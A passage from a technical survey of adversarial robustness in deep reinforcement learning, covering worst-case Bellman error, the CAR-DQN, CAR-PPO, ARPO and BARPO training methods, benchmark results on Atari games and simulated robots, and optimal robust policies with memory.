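where a*(o) is the action of the Bellman-optimal policy at o. Each step under attack then gives up at most η compared with acting optimally from there on. With discounting, the losses add up to at most η/(1 − γ), so the policy's worst-case value is at least V*(s) − η/(1 − γ) at every state. The case η = 0 gives the existence theorem.

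This bound is exact in both small examples. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.0025 per mistake adds up to 0.25 in the number-matching task, and a loss of 1 per mistake adds up to 100 in the three-state example.

The bound also shows that a boundary between actions does little harm when Q* changes slowly between nearby states. If Q* changes by at most L times the distance between two states, then η is at most 2Lε, because two actions that tie at the boundary are still nearly equal close to it. The loss is then at most 2Lε/(1 − γ), or 200Lε when γ = 0.99. With that γ and a budget of ε = 0.05, this bound alone guarantees a loss below 1 only if L is below 0.1.

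## 2024 to 2025: why ordinary training misses the robust policy

Under the consistency assumption, an attack does not reduce the Bellman-optimal policy's return. DQN is designed to learn that policy, yet small perturbations make ordinary DQN agents fail. Li and colleagues attribute this failure to DQN's loss, which averages error over sampled states. The loss can be tiny even if the action values are badly wrong in a few states, and an adversary can steer the agent's observations to those states.

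### Average error and largest error

Let e(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q*(s, a) be the error in an estimated action value. Its overall size depends on the norm:

- The L1 norm adds up |e| over all actions and integrates it over all states.
- The Lp norm does the same with |e|ᵖ and then takes the p-th root. A higher p gives large errors more weight.
- The L∞ norm is the largest |e| anywhere, ignoring sets of zero volume.

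In the earlier example, positions run from −1 to 1, and at position s, moving right earns a reward of s and moving left earns −s. With steps of 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the better action's Q* value exceeds the other's by less than 2.2 everywhere. Suppose a network's estimates equal Q* except on 40 spikes, spaced 0.05 apart and each a millionth wide. On a spike, the estimate for the better action is 3 too low, so the agent picks the wrong one.

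The L1 error is 40 × 0.000001 × 3, or 0.00012, and the agent errs on only 0.002% of the interval. But with a budget of 0.05, the adversary can show the agent a spike in almost every state. Without an attack, an agent that starts near 0.5 will almost certainly miss the spikes and earn about 60. If the adversary shows it a spike at every step, it walks back towards 0 and earns about −40.

The L2 error is 0.019 and falls to 0.00019 if the spikes are ten thousand times thinner, but the L∞ error stays at 3 no matter how thin they are.

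Li and colleagues proved a theorem about this interval. A state is vulnerable here if some observation within ε of it makes the agent take an action that is not best at the true state. O(δ) means at most a constant times δ.

1. For every finite p ≥ 1 and every δ > 0, there is a Q with an Lp error of at most δ that picks a wrong action only on a set of length O(δ), yet the vulnerable states have the same total length as the whole interval.
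2. For every small enough δ > 0, every Q with an L∞ error of at most δ picks a wrong action only on a set of length O(δ), and its vulnerable states have a total length of 2ε + O(δ).

The second half holds because the two actions' values differ by more than 2|s|. If each estimate is off by at most δ, the estimates can rank the actions wrongly only at states within δ of 0, so only states within ε + δ of 0 are vulnerable.

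The 2ε remains even if the agent knows Q* exactly. Since this example has no ORP, the theorem does not show that a small L∞ error produces one.

Suppose the consistency assumption holds and, at every state, the best action has a value at least g higher than any other action's. If every value estimate is off by less than g/2, the agent picks the best action on every observation, so its policy is an ORP. In the three-state example, with the adversary confined to the intrinsic neighbourhoods, g is 1, so the policy is an ORP if every error is below 0.5.

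The theorem in the 2024 and 2025 work proves that a small average error is not sufficient for robustness. In their December 2025 paper, Li and colleagues describe that work as showing something stronger, that a small L∞ error is necessary. But an agent can be robust with a huge L∞ error, since adding 1,000 to every estimate changes no action.

The theorem shows that a small average error permits spikes, not that training produces them. Li and colleagues leave to future work the question of how agents arrive at vulnerable networks. A small average error can also rule out large spikes when the state space is small. The three-state example has only six action values, so an average error below 1/12 keeps each error below 0.5. On a line, if the error cannot change faster than a slope L, a spike of height h adds at least about h²/L to the L1 error. In d dimensions, the spike's volume shrinks like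 (h/L)ᵈ, so for an image with 7,056 pixels, a small average error rules out almost no spikes.

### From Bellman error to value error

Nobody knows Q* for an Atari game, so training cannot measure e directly. DQN instead reduces the Bellman error, the gap between Q(s, a) and its target

TQ(s, a) = E [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) ]

If this gap is at most b everywhere, the value error is under control. T brings Q and Q* closer together by a factor of γ and leaves Q* unchanged, so

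max |Q − Q*| ≤ b + γ max |Q − Q*|, and therefore max |Q − Q*| ≤ b / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the value error can be a hundred times the Bellman error. To guarantee a value error below 0.5 in the three-state example, the Bellman error must stay below 0.005.

A small average Bellman error gives no such guarantee. Li and colleagues prove this by adding a narrow bump of height h to the values of one action. The bump causes Bellman errors only at the states it covers and at states that can reach them in one move. As the bump narrows, the average Bellman error goes to zero, but the largest value error stays at h.

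The agent also measures Bellman errors only in states it visits. The L∞ guarantee still holds, with a larger constant, if the agent visits every state and action with at least a minimum density. Li and colleagues argue that exploring with random actions ensures this, but random actions only make the agent try every move in the states it reaches, which do not include perturbed screens.

The paper's appendix covers the case where the visits fall on separate points, as they must in a game with finitely many screens. No norm works in this case, because the measured Bellman error can be zero while the estimates are arbitrarily wrong at every point not visited. For Atari, replacing the average error over visited screens with the largest one is therefore not enough, and the loss must also include the perturbed screens.

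### The CAR-DQN loss

CAR-DQN does include them. Li and colleagues derive its loss in four steps.

1. Start from the largest Bellman error, with each state and action weighted by how often the agent visits it: sup d(s, a) |TQ(s, a) − Q(s, a)|.
2. Extend the error to perturbed observations: sup d(s, a) max_{o ∈ B(s)} |TQ(o, a) − Q(o, a)|. Li and colleagues present this as equal to the first expression. In general it is only an upper bound, because the weight belongs to s and not to o, but lowering an upper bound still serves the purpose.
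3. Replace TQ(o, a) with TQ(s, a). The environment moves on from the true state s, so the agent has no reward or next state for o.
4. Replace the supremum with a weighted sum over a batch of stored transitions, so that every sample contributes to learning.

The result is

Σ_i α_i f_i, with f_i = max_{o ∈ B(s_i)} | r_i + γ max_a′ Q̄(s_i′, a′) − Q(o, a_i) |

Here Q̄ is a less frequently updated copy of the network, and the weights α_i are proportional to exp(f_i / λ) and sum to 1. With λ = 1 and errors of 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 9%, 24% and 67%. As λ approaches 0, only the largest error counts, and as λ grows, the sum approaches a plain average.

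To find the maximum over o, CAR-DQN uses either PGD or interval bounds on the network's output.

The third step changes the objective by at most the largest weighted difference between TQ(o, a) and TQ(s, a). In a smooth environment, this difference is at most proportional to ε. Li and colleagues warn that once the loss falls below this difference, further training can make the original objective worse.

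A later method, *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), also computes its targets from true states. Its agent acts on attacked observations during training, whereas CAR-DQN's agent acts on true ones.

The substitution assumes that o is a noisy picture of s, not another state with different values. The three-state example shows what happens when this assumption is false. Suppose the adversary can show any state, and every state and action has equal weight. Each action gives a reward of 1 in some states and 0 in others, so a single estimate has to match targets that differ by 1. Its largest error is then at least 0.5, and the loss reaches this minimum only when every estimate is 50. The two actions then tie, and however the agent breaks the tie, a deterministic policy guarantees at most 33.7 from S1. If the adversary stays within the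 intrinsic neighbourhoods, the loss is zero at Q*.

### Results on four Atari games

For every robust method, Li and colleagues started with the same trained DQN agent and trained for another 4.5 million steps. They raised the budget gradually to 1/255 and tested each agent over 50 episodes. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then the score under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255.

| Method | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
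|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 33.9 / 0 | 1,317 / 22 | 41,492 / 0 |
| SA-DQN, PGD | 33.6 / 23.4 | 1,249 / 966 | 33,380 / 20,482 |
| CAR-DQN, PGD | 34.0 / 33.7 | 1,307 / 1,243 | 49,700 / 43,286 |
| SA-DQN, bounds | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 46,372 / 44,960 |
| RADIAL | 33.1 / 33.3 | 1,342 / 1,342 | 46,224 / 45,990 |
| WocaR | 30.8 / 31.0 | 1,315 / 1,312 | 43,686 / 45,636 |
| CAR-DQN, bounds | 33.2 / 33.2 | 1,350 / 1,348 | 49,398 / 49,456 |

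On Pong, every robust method kept a perfect score of 21 under attack. CAR-DQN's advantage was largest among the methods that use PGD. Among the four that use bounds, it led clearly only on RoadRunner, where it also had the lowest action certification rate, at 76.0% compared with 99.4% for RADIAL. The PGD version of CAR-DQN had a certification rate of zero on all four games. Training CAR-DQN took about 14 hours, compared with 12 for RADIAL and 27 for SA-DQN.

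Li and colleagues later attacked the same kinds of agents with larger budgets than the agents had trained for. On BankHeist at 5/255, CAR-DQN with bounds scored 1,191 under PGD, and the next best method scored 1,094. On RoadRunner, RADIAL did better than CAR-DQN, scoring 42,162 to 28,588 at 3/255 and 23,248 to 15,592 at 5/255.

Li and colleagues attribute RADIAL's advantage to its safety margin and loose bounds, which make its constraint stricter than the nominal budget. However, RADIAL's performance is sensitive to the size of the margin. With a margin of half the gap between the two actions' estimates, RADIAL scored 46,224 on RoadRunner without an attack. Its score fell to 14,678 with a quarter of the gap and to 3,992 with three quarters.

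### Whether the norm explains the robustness

To test their explanation, Li and colleagues trained agents to minimise the L1 or L2 norm of the Bellman error and compared them with CAR-DQN at λ = 1, their approximation to minimising the L∞ norm. On RoadRunner, the attack cut the L1 agent's score from 43,795 to 0, while the CAR-DQN agent's score fell only from 49,500 to 48,230.

This comparison changes two things. The L1 and L2 losses use only true screens, while the CAR-DQN loss also searches for the worst perturbed screen. A separate experiment on λ helps separate their effects, because with λ = ∞ the loss is a plain average over the batch but still uses perturbed screens.

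| Loss | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, true screens | 33.9 / 0 | 1,326 / 27 | 43,795 / 0 |
| L2, true screens | 21.8 / 21.7 | 1,315 / 19 | 30,620 / 0 |
| Perturbed screens, plain average (λ = ∞) | 31.5 / 30.9 | 1,326 / 1,316 | 40,890 / 36,760 |
| Perturbed screens, soft weights (λ = 1) | 33.3 / 33.2 | 1,356 / 1,357 | 49,500 / 48,230 |
| Perturbed screens, largest error only (λ = 0) | 31.6 / 31.5 | 1,308 / 1,289 | 25,160 / 24,540 |

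Most of the robustness comes from the perturbed screens. On RoadRunner, adding them to a plain average raised the score under attack from 0 to 36,760, and giving more weight to large errors added another 11,470. The setting closest to a true L∞ norm, λ = 0, did worst of the three on RoadRunner. Li and colleagues attribute this to wasted samples, since only one transition in each batch contributes.

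So the experiments support taking the largest error within each perturbation set. The evidence for also taking the largest error across states is weaker, because putting some extra weight on states with large errors helps, but ignoring all the other states hurts.

The L2 agent on Freeway does not fit the theory, since it scored nearly the same with and without the attack. An agent that mostly ignored the screen would do so too.

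### Equal scores without optimal play

CAR-DQN's matching scores with and without an attack do not prove that it found the best policy, since a robust but poor policy can also score the same in both cases. In Li and colleagues' results, for example, RADIAL with the wide margin scored 3,992 on RoadRunner both without an attack and under both attacks at all three budgets.

CAR-DQN's scores on RoadRunner are high and nearly the same with and without attacks, which shows that an agent can be robust to these attacks at this budget without losing much score. But even the highest possible game score would not show that a policy is Bellman-optimal, because training clips every reward to between −1 and 1, and the best policy for the training problem may therefore differ from the best policy for the game.

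### The counterpart for PPO

PPO learns action probabilities directly, so Li and colleagues measure its error in those probabilities. They describe each PPO update as a step towards an improved policy φ, which favours actions that turned out better than expected. Ordinary PPO averages the KL divergence between the current policy and φ over the states it visits.

The theory parallels the one for action values. In some MDPs, a policy can have an arbitrarily small average divergence and still be vulnerable at almost every state. If the largest weighted divergence is small, Li and colleagues give the volume of vulnerable states as 2ε plus a term for states where φ gives two actions nearly equal probability. They state this for any MDP, but 2ε is correct only for a single boundary point on a line. Two boundary points that are far apart give 4ε.

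Their method, CAR-PPO, changes the ratio that PPO clips. For an action a taken in state s, with A measuring how much better it did than expected, the main term is

min_{o ∈ B(s)} min { x(o) A, clip(x(o), 1 − η, 1 + η) A }, with x(o) = π(a | o) / π_old(a | s)

Training increases this term. If the action did well, the minimum falls on the observation where the action is least likely, so training raises its probability there. If the action did badly, the minimum falls where the action is most likely, so training lowers its probability there. Soft weights again emphasise the worst samples in a batch. Li and colleagues add this loss to the ordinary PPO loss with a weight κ of 0.1, 0.3 or 1, so the designer still has to choose the trade-off.

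They tested CAR-PPO on four simulated robots, training 17 agents per method and reporting the median performer. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then the lowest score under six attacks, including the learned adversary and PA-AD.

| Method | Hopper (0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) | HalfCheetah (0.15) | Ant (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,622 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
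| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| CAR-PPO, PGD | 3,711 / 1,652 | 4,755 / 4,303 | 5,053 / 4,860 | 5,029 / 3,099 |

On every robot, CAR-PPO's worst score is higher than that of the other methods compared. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, each of the six attacks lowers its score by less than a tenth, but on Hopper at least one lowers it by more than half. The comparison leaves out PA-ATLA, whose lowest score on Ant in its own tests was 2,986, close to CAR-PPO's.

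Each column also uses a single budget for all of a robot's sensor readings. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) points out that readings differ in physical meaning and in how strongly they affect the policy, and that a budget suited to one training method can be unsuitable for another.

CAR-PPO's performance depends heavily on λ. On Walker2d, the version in the table uses λ = 100. Its worst score was 1,098 with λ = 10 and 1,362 with λ = 1,000, both not far above SA-PPO's 997. Li and colleagues tried three values per robot with each of two ways of searching for the worst observation. In seven of these eight comparisons, the value used in their main results scored highest under attack. A designer who must fix λ before knowing the attacks should expect lower scores than those in the table.

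## December 2025: the conflict that remains in policy-gradient training

Adversarial training often produces agents that are hard to attack but poor at the task. This drop in performance is avoidable if the ISA-MDP describes the task, because the Bellman-optimal policy is then also an ORP. In the conference slides *Adversarial Robustness of RL*, Li (2024) described the possible lack of an ORP as a "potential conflict between robustness and policy optimality". In a December 2025 paper, Li and colleagues instead attribute the conflict to the training method. They argue that ordinary and adversarial training share the same best policy, but that gradient methods stop at a different suboptimal policy in each case.

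### Where gradient training stops

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO move a network's parameters θ in the direction that raises the return fastest. Ordinary training raises the average of V_π(s) over starting states. Adversarially robust policy optimization (ARPO) raises the average of the worst-case value W_π(s). Let J(θ) be whichever average the method uses. A first-order stationary policy (FOSP) satisfies

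∇J(θ) = 0 and ∇²J(θ) ⪯ 0

The first condition means that the slope is zero in every direction, and the second means that the surface does not curve upwards in any direction. The best policy normally meets both conditions, but so does a poor policy that is only a local maximum.

In a finite MDP, ordinary training has no such suboptimal local maxima if the agent stores a separate probability for each state and action and may start in any state. If a policy is not optimal, some action in some state is better than the policy's average there, and shifting a little probability to that action raises the return. Every stationary point is therefore a Bellman-optimal policy, and in an ISA-MDP every Bellman-optimal policy is an ORP. So if ordinary training settles on a fragile policy, the cause must be the network, the limited sample of states used in training, or a task that is not an ISA-MDP.

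### The convergence theorem

Li and colleagues prove that ARPO approaches a point where the gradient is small. After K updates,

(1/K) Σ_k E ‖∇J(θ_k)‖² ≤ 4σ √(ΔL/K) + 2M²δ/μ

Here Δ is the gap between the initial and the best worst-case return, L bounds how fast the gradient of J can change, and σ² bounds the sampling noise. In the last term, δ measures how far from its goal the search for each perturbation stops, and M bounds how fast the policy gradient changes with the perturbation. Halving the first term takes four times as many updates, but more updates do not shrink the last term.

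The proof assumes that the sampled gradients are smooth and bounded, their noise is bounded, and the distribution of visited states changes smoothly. It also assumes that the function the adversary minimizes is strongly convex over the whole perturbation set, with μ measuring how strongly it curves. There is then a single worst perturbation, which moves smoothly as the policy changes.

Smoothness is plausible for many networks, but strong convexity is not. For an action a, the adversary minimizes an estimated return times log π(a | o). If that estimate is positive for every action, the assumption requires log π(a | o) to be strongly convex in o for every action. Each probability π(a | o) would then be strictly convex too, and so would their sum, but that sum is always 1, and a constant is not strictly convex. So no policy can meet the assumption when all rewards are positive.

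Li and colleagues concede that smoothness and strong convexity may not strictly hold for deep networks, and say that the proof is not their main contribution. Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem cannot prove that ARPO misses the best policy, because the gradient is normally zero at the best policy too.

### A trap in a two-state example

The paper's appendix contains a more convincing argument, an example with two states ("low" and "high") and two actions ("push" and "rest"). The discount factor is 0.9, and the adversary may show the agent either state at any time.

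| True state | Push | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | reward −0.45, 30% chance that the next state is high | reward −0.1, 1% chance |
| High | reward 0.5, 80% chance that the next state is high | reward 0.5, 1% chance |

Pushing is best in both states, so the consistency assumption holds and "always push" is an ORP. The table gives returns averaged over the two starting states.

| Policy | No attack | Strongest attack |
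|---|---|---|
| Always rest | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Rest on seeing low, push on seeing high | 0.23 | −2.09 |
| Push with probability 0.34, whatever it sees | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| Always push | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Suppose the agent starts with "always rest". Under ordinary training, it first learns to push in the high state, which raises its return from −0.65 to 0.23. Once it pushes there more than about 78% of the time, pushing in the low state also raises its return, and the agent ends at "always push".

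ARPO cannot follow this route. As soon as the agent pushes more often on seeing "high" than on seeing "low", the adversary swaps the two observations. The agent then loses reward by pushing in the low state and rests in the high state, where pushing would have helped. With a complete swap, its return is −2.09, the lowest of any policy.

The agent could instead raise both probabilities together, so that its observations do not matter. But its return then falls until it pushes about 34% of the time, and recovers to −0.65 only at about 63%. Every small change to "always rest" therefore lowers the worst-case return, so gradient training that starts there stays at that policy. The gradient at "always rest" is not zero, but the policy is stationary because the only improving directions would require probabilities below 0.

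Li and colleagues report that in a simple ISA-MDP, training ends in a trap of this kind from about a third of starting policies. They prove that the policies an attack cannot harm form two pieces joined at a single policy, which pushes about 78% of the time. The shape of this set alone does not support their inference that adversarial training has more isolated stationary points, because training can also pass through policies that an attack does harm.

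The example supports only half of the paper's claim. It shows that adversarial training can get stuck at a robust but poor policy, but ordinary training finds the ORP here, and the resulting policy is not fragile.

### What adversarial training cost four robots

The main experiment compares ordinary PPO with ARPO on the four simulated robots from the CAR-PPO tests. As in those tests, Li and colleagues report the median performer among 17 agents per method and define the worst score as the lowest under six attacks.

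| Robot (budget) | PPO, no attack | PPO, worst | ARPO, no attack | ARPO, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

ARPO raised the worst score on every robot but lowered the natural return by 32% to 72%. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the natural return was already so low that the attacks could reduce it only slightly.

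On Hopper, one attack based on value estimates raised the ARPO agent's score by half, to 3,156. A Bellman-optimal policy cannot gain from false observations, so this agent's policy was not Bellman-optimal.

The worst scores may still be too high. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) shows that the best settings for a learned adversary differ from agent to agent, so testing only a few can overstate robustness.

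### The proposed mechanism

Li and colleagues attribute the results to how the adversary reshapes the return as a function of the policy's parameters. The adversary barely lowers the return of robust policies but sharply lowers that of fragile ones. Paths to better policies often pass through fragile ones, as in the two-state example, so the adversary creates valleys along these paths. Training then stops at a robust local optimum whose return may be low.

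The evidence for this in neural networks is indirect. The paper's pictures of the surface are schematic, and its experiments measure returns, not gradients or curvature at the end of training. The ARPO agents might therefore have stopped at a stationary policy or just learned slowly from noisy data.

The robot experiments also use a weaker adversary than the strongest one in the theory. At each visited state, the practical version of ARPO searches for the observation that most reduces PPO's clipped objective for the action the agent took. This search ignores how an error now could combine with later errors.

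### BARPO: choosing a less damaging adversary

The paper's remedy is bilevel adversarially robust policy optimization (BARPO). "Bilevel" means the adversary solves one problem and the agent then solves another, taking the adversary's answer as given. BARPO's adversary looks for the observation that changes the agent's behaviour most, whether or not the change does harm.

1. The agent acts on true observations for 2,048 steps.
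2. A value network estimates how much better or worse each action did than expected.
3. For each visited state s, ten noisy gradient steps search B(s) for the observation o with the largest KL divergence between π(· | s) and π(· | o).
4. Holding o fixed, the method changes the policy so that good actions become more likely on o and bad ones less likely. It clips the change as in PPO.
5. It combines this adversarial loss, with a weight κ, with the ordinary PPO loss on true observations.

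The budget grows from zero to its full size over the first three quarters of training. SA-PPO searches B(s) in the same way but penalizes the change in behaviour itself, whereas BARPO allows the change if the new behaviour earns reward.

In the two-state example, BARPO without the PPO loss removes the trap. The adversary always shows the wrong state, because that changes the agent's behaviour most. Training is then the same as ordinary training with the two observations swapped, and it takes the agent from "always rest" to "always push".

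BARPO's objective is less reliable outside the ISA-MDP. In the three-state example with no ORP, suppose an agent nearly always picks A1 on seeing S1 and A2 on seeing S2 or S3. BARPO's adversary shows the agent a misleading observation in every state, which makes it pick the rewarded action each time and earn nearly 100. With unaltered observations, the agent earns almost nothing. The ordinary PPO loss counteracts such solutions as well as speeding up training.

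Li and colleagues justify the choice of adversary with a theorem. If an adversary finds a perturbation by gradient descent on the return, the harm it does is at least roughly proportional to the KL divergence it causes. BARPO's adversary follows the KL divergence instead, so the theorem does not cover it. A switch between two equally good actions can cause a large divergence without doing any harm.

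### Results, ablations and cost

Each cell gives the natural return, then the worst score under the six attacks.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARPO without the PPO loss | 3,675 / 1,037 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 3,647 / 2,659 |
| ARPO with the PPO loss | 3,699 / 1,130 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 5,390 / 1,185 |
| BARPO with the PPO loss | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

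Even without the PPO loss, BARPO beat plain ARPO on both measures on every robot, although its worst score on Hopper was only 36 points higher. Adding the PPO loss to ARPO recovered most of the natural return, but Li and colleagues found this combination much easier to attack than BARPO on HalfCheetah and Ant.

They also tested Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with 348 sensor readings, under four attacks, but not under the learned adversary or PA-AD. Without an attack, plain ARPO scored only 551, compared with 5,227 for ordinary PPO and 6,177 for BARPO without the PPO loss. With the PPO loss, BARPO scored 6,615 without an attack and at least 6,031 under the four attacks. SA-PPO scored slightly lower, at 6,315 and 5,889 respectively.

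The choice of the weight κ still involves a tradeoff between natural return and worst score. On Ant, raising κ from 0.1 to 1 lowered the natural return from 5,596 to 5,024 and raised the worst score from 439 to 2,825. On HalfCheetah, the same change lowered the natural return by 1,290 points and raised the worst score by 2,687. On Hopper, κ = 0.3 gave the best results on both measures.

Two of the ablations provide less evidence than they seem to. One compares BARPO with a version that uses the KL search in an ordinary minimax problem, but that version's scores are identical to SA-PPO's in the main comparison, so the ablation adds no new evidence. In the other, BARPO is insensitive to the number and size of the search steps. Its worst score for Ant is 4,171, the same as its score under Robust Sarsa in the main experiment. PA-AD lowered the score to 2,825 in that experiment, so this ablation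 seems to leave out the strongest attacks.

Training took about 2 hours on a CPU for three of the robots and 9 hours for Ant. This is roughly twice the time for ordinary PPO and similar to other robust methods.

BARPO's worst scores were higher than those of SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR on all four robots in the main comparison. But the comparison did not include CAR-PPO, whose scores in its own tests with the same budgets were higher than BARPO's on both measures for every robot.

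The proposed mechanism does not easily explain this, because CAR-PPO chooses its perturbations the same way as ARPO. It differs from ARPO with the PPO loss mainly by giving extra weight, which is tuned, to the worst samples. Training against the more damaging observations therefore does not by itself prevent a high return.

### Failed optimization or a real conflict

Li and colleagues attribute the lost return to a failure of optimization. They argue that a policy that is both robust and high-scoring exists, but ARPO does not find it. The robot results support this explanation for most of the loss. ARPO is designed to maximize the worst-case return, yet on Walker2d its worst score was 1,270, while BARPO without the PPO loss reached 3,473. On HalfCheetah, CAR-PPO scored 5,053 without an attack and at least 4,860 under the attacks, so ARPO's loss of 3,636 points of natural return was not necessary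 for robustness. Neither comparison depends on the ISA-MDP.

But the aims may also really conflict. Robots choose from a continuous range of actions, so an intrinsic neighbourhood may contain little more than the true state, while the training and the attacks use the full budget. The theorem that both kinds of training have the same best policy then does not apply, and the policy with the best worst-case return may have to give up some natural return. Li and colleagues expect their analysis to extend to settings without this shared optimum, but better optimization there cannot recover all the lost natural return.

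A real conflict between return with and without an attack is most plausible on Hopper. The ORP of an ISA-MDP loses no return under attack, but every agent in these comparisons that scored above 3,000 without an attack lost more than half of its return under at least one attack. Better training might close this gap, or attacks with a budget of 0.075 might hide information that the robot needs to stay upright.

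*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a problem with overly aggressive attacks that fits both readings. Such attacks can make a task effectively unsolvable, which is a real conflict, and they can leave the agent with almost no reward to learn from, which is a training failure.

*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) offers another explanation. Methods that prepare for the worst true state consistent with an observation tend to be too cautious when attacks are weak or absent. The paper hypothesizes that these methods fail to account for partial observability, and it proposes an objective based on the agent's beliefs about the true state. If the hypothesis is right, some of the lost return comes from preparing for unlikely states, and a better optimizer for the same worst-case objective would not recover it.

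### An experiment that would separate the readings

Trained agents alone cannot settle the question, because a robust policy's loss of natural return may or may not be avoidable. In the two-state example it is avoidable, since ARPO can stop at a robust policy with a return of −0.65 when 1.03 is possible. In the three-state example it is unavoidable. The stationary policy with the best worst-case return from S1 earns about 60.7, while the Bellman-optimal policy earns 100 without an attack.

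Researchers could measure the two causes separately on problems small enough to solve exactly. For a given distribution of starting states, they would compute the Bellman-optimal policy and the policy with the best worst-case return. If several policies tie for the best worst-case return, they would take the one with the highest natural return. The natural return that a trained agent loses then splits into two parts:

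lost return = (Bellman-optimal − best robust) + (best robust − trained)

The first bracket is the return lost to the conflict, and no training method that reaches the best worst-case return can avoid this loss. The second measures how far training ended from the best robust policy. In the two-state example, the conflict doesn't reduce the return, and the trap reduces it by about 1.67. In the three-state example starting in S1, the conflict reduces the return by about 39.3 even if training works perfectly.

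The test should cover many environments, each with both the full perturbation sets B(s) and the intrinsic neighbourhoods B*(s). Researchers can compute both when they know Q*. With B*(s), the existence theorem guarantees that the first bracket is zero, so any loss must come from training. With B(s), a loss would show a real conflict if it matched the first bracket and persisted across different starting policies, optimizers and network sizes. Finding the best robust policy is NP-hard in general but feasible with a handful of states.

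No such exact solution is available for the robots, but researchers could run a simpler test by continuing ARPO training from a finished CAR-PPO agent. If the agent kept its high natural return and its worst score did not fall, this would suggest that ARPO from scratch had missed a better solution under its own objective. If its natural return fell while its worst score rose, even under newly trained attacks, the two aims would conflict at least among policies near that agent.

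## 2026: policies with memory

The 2020 theorem covers only stationary policies, and Zhang and colleagues suggested trying history-dependent ones next. Memory could help an agent rule out some of the states that a false observation suggests. In September 2026, Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that some SA-MDPs have no ORP even among policies with memory. They also gave an algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy for a given distribution of starting states.

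### Tracking the possible true states

The recurrent agents in the 2021 ATLA experiments had to learn what to remember. Sun and Zheng (2024) instead gave the agent an explicit rule in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. The agent keeps a belief M, the set of true states consistent with everything it has observed and done.

1. At the start, M contains every state that could have produced the first observation.
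2. After an action, the agent replaces M with all the states that the action could have led to from a member of M.
3. When the next observation arrives, the agent removes the states that could not have produced it.
4. The agent takes the action with the best worst case over M, which is the action that maximizes min_{m ∈ M} Q(m, a).

Training uses the same worst-case rule in its targets. Sun and Zheng note that the learned values may never converge, which is consistent with the possible lack of an ORP. They bound the eventual loss only for a version without the history. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, that bound is informative only if the reward changes by less than about 0.0025 over a distance of epsilon, even when the transition probabilities are the same in every state.

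The method was tested on a continuous grid with a gold cell and a bomb. Under the PA-AD attack with a budget of 0.5, its agent averaged 177, while DQN, SA-DQN and WocaR all scored below −35. Under a PGD attack, the full method scored 176, an ordinary DQN agent acting on one predicted state scored 46, and the worst-case rule without the history scored −71.

For Atari games, Sun and Zheng replaced the history with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images. It turns each altered screen into several cleaned ones, which serve as the belief. On Pong, with a budget of 15/255, this agent scored 19.3 under PA-AD, while SA-DQN scored −20. But an ordinary DQN agent that acted on a single cleaned screen scored 18.8, so nearly all of the gain came from cleaning the image, and the Atari results provide little evidence about whether memory helps.

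*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* isolates the effect of history better. On a small continuous grid, an agent with a history-based belief averaged 2.0 under an attack designed for its decision rule. An agent that applied the worst-case rule to the current observation alone averaged −26.0, and ordinary Q-learning averaged −20.8. The belief in this test relied on an exact model of how the agent moves.

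On a discrete 5-by-5 grid, the same kind of agent was far too cautious. Without an attack it averaged −687, compared with 7 for ordinary Q-learning, because its belief seldom narrowed to one cell and about 70% of its episodes ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. It averaged −159 against attackers that saw only the true state, but −435 against attackers that also saw its belief, so the weaker attack understated its vulnerability.

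In the three-state example, a belief of this kind is useless because M never shrinks. Every observation fits every state, and either action maps the full set of states back to the full set. If the agent breaks ties consistently, it repeats one action forever. The better of the two resulting policies, "always A2", guarantees only 33.0, compared with 50 for the coin flip, which needs no memory.

### For a fixed start, a best policy exists

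Kaplowitz and colleagues let the agent and the adversary use everything they have seen and done. The agent remembers its observations and actions but never sees its rewards. The adversary also sees the true states and the agent's actions.

They proved that, for any fixed distribution of starting states in a finite problem, some policy has the highest worst-case return. They also proved that a policy has this property exactly when it is part of a Nash equilibrium with some adversary. The proof that an equilibrium exists has four steps.

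1. Stop the game after N steps. Each side then has finitely many deterministic plans, where a plan fixes a choice for every possible history.
2. Let each side draw a plan at random. The expected return is linear in each side's probabilities, so von Neumann's minimax theorem provides an equilibrium.
3. A player with full memory can replace the single draw with random choices along the way, without changing the probability of any outcome. This is a theorem by Kuhn.
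4. Let N grow. The rewards after step N add up to at most a constant times γᴺ, so a sequence of these equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the endless game.

Stationary policies do not allow the third step, because an agent that tosses a coin once to choose between "always A1" and "always A2" has to remember the result.

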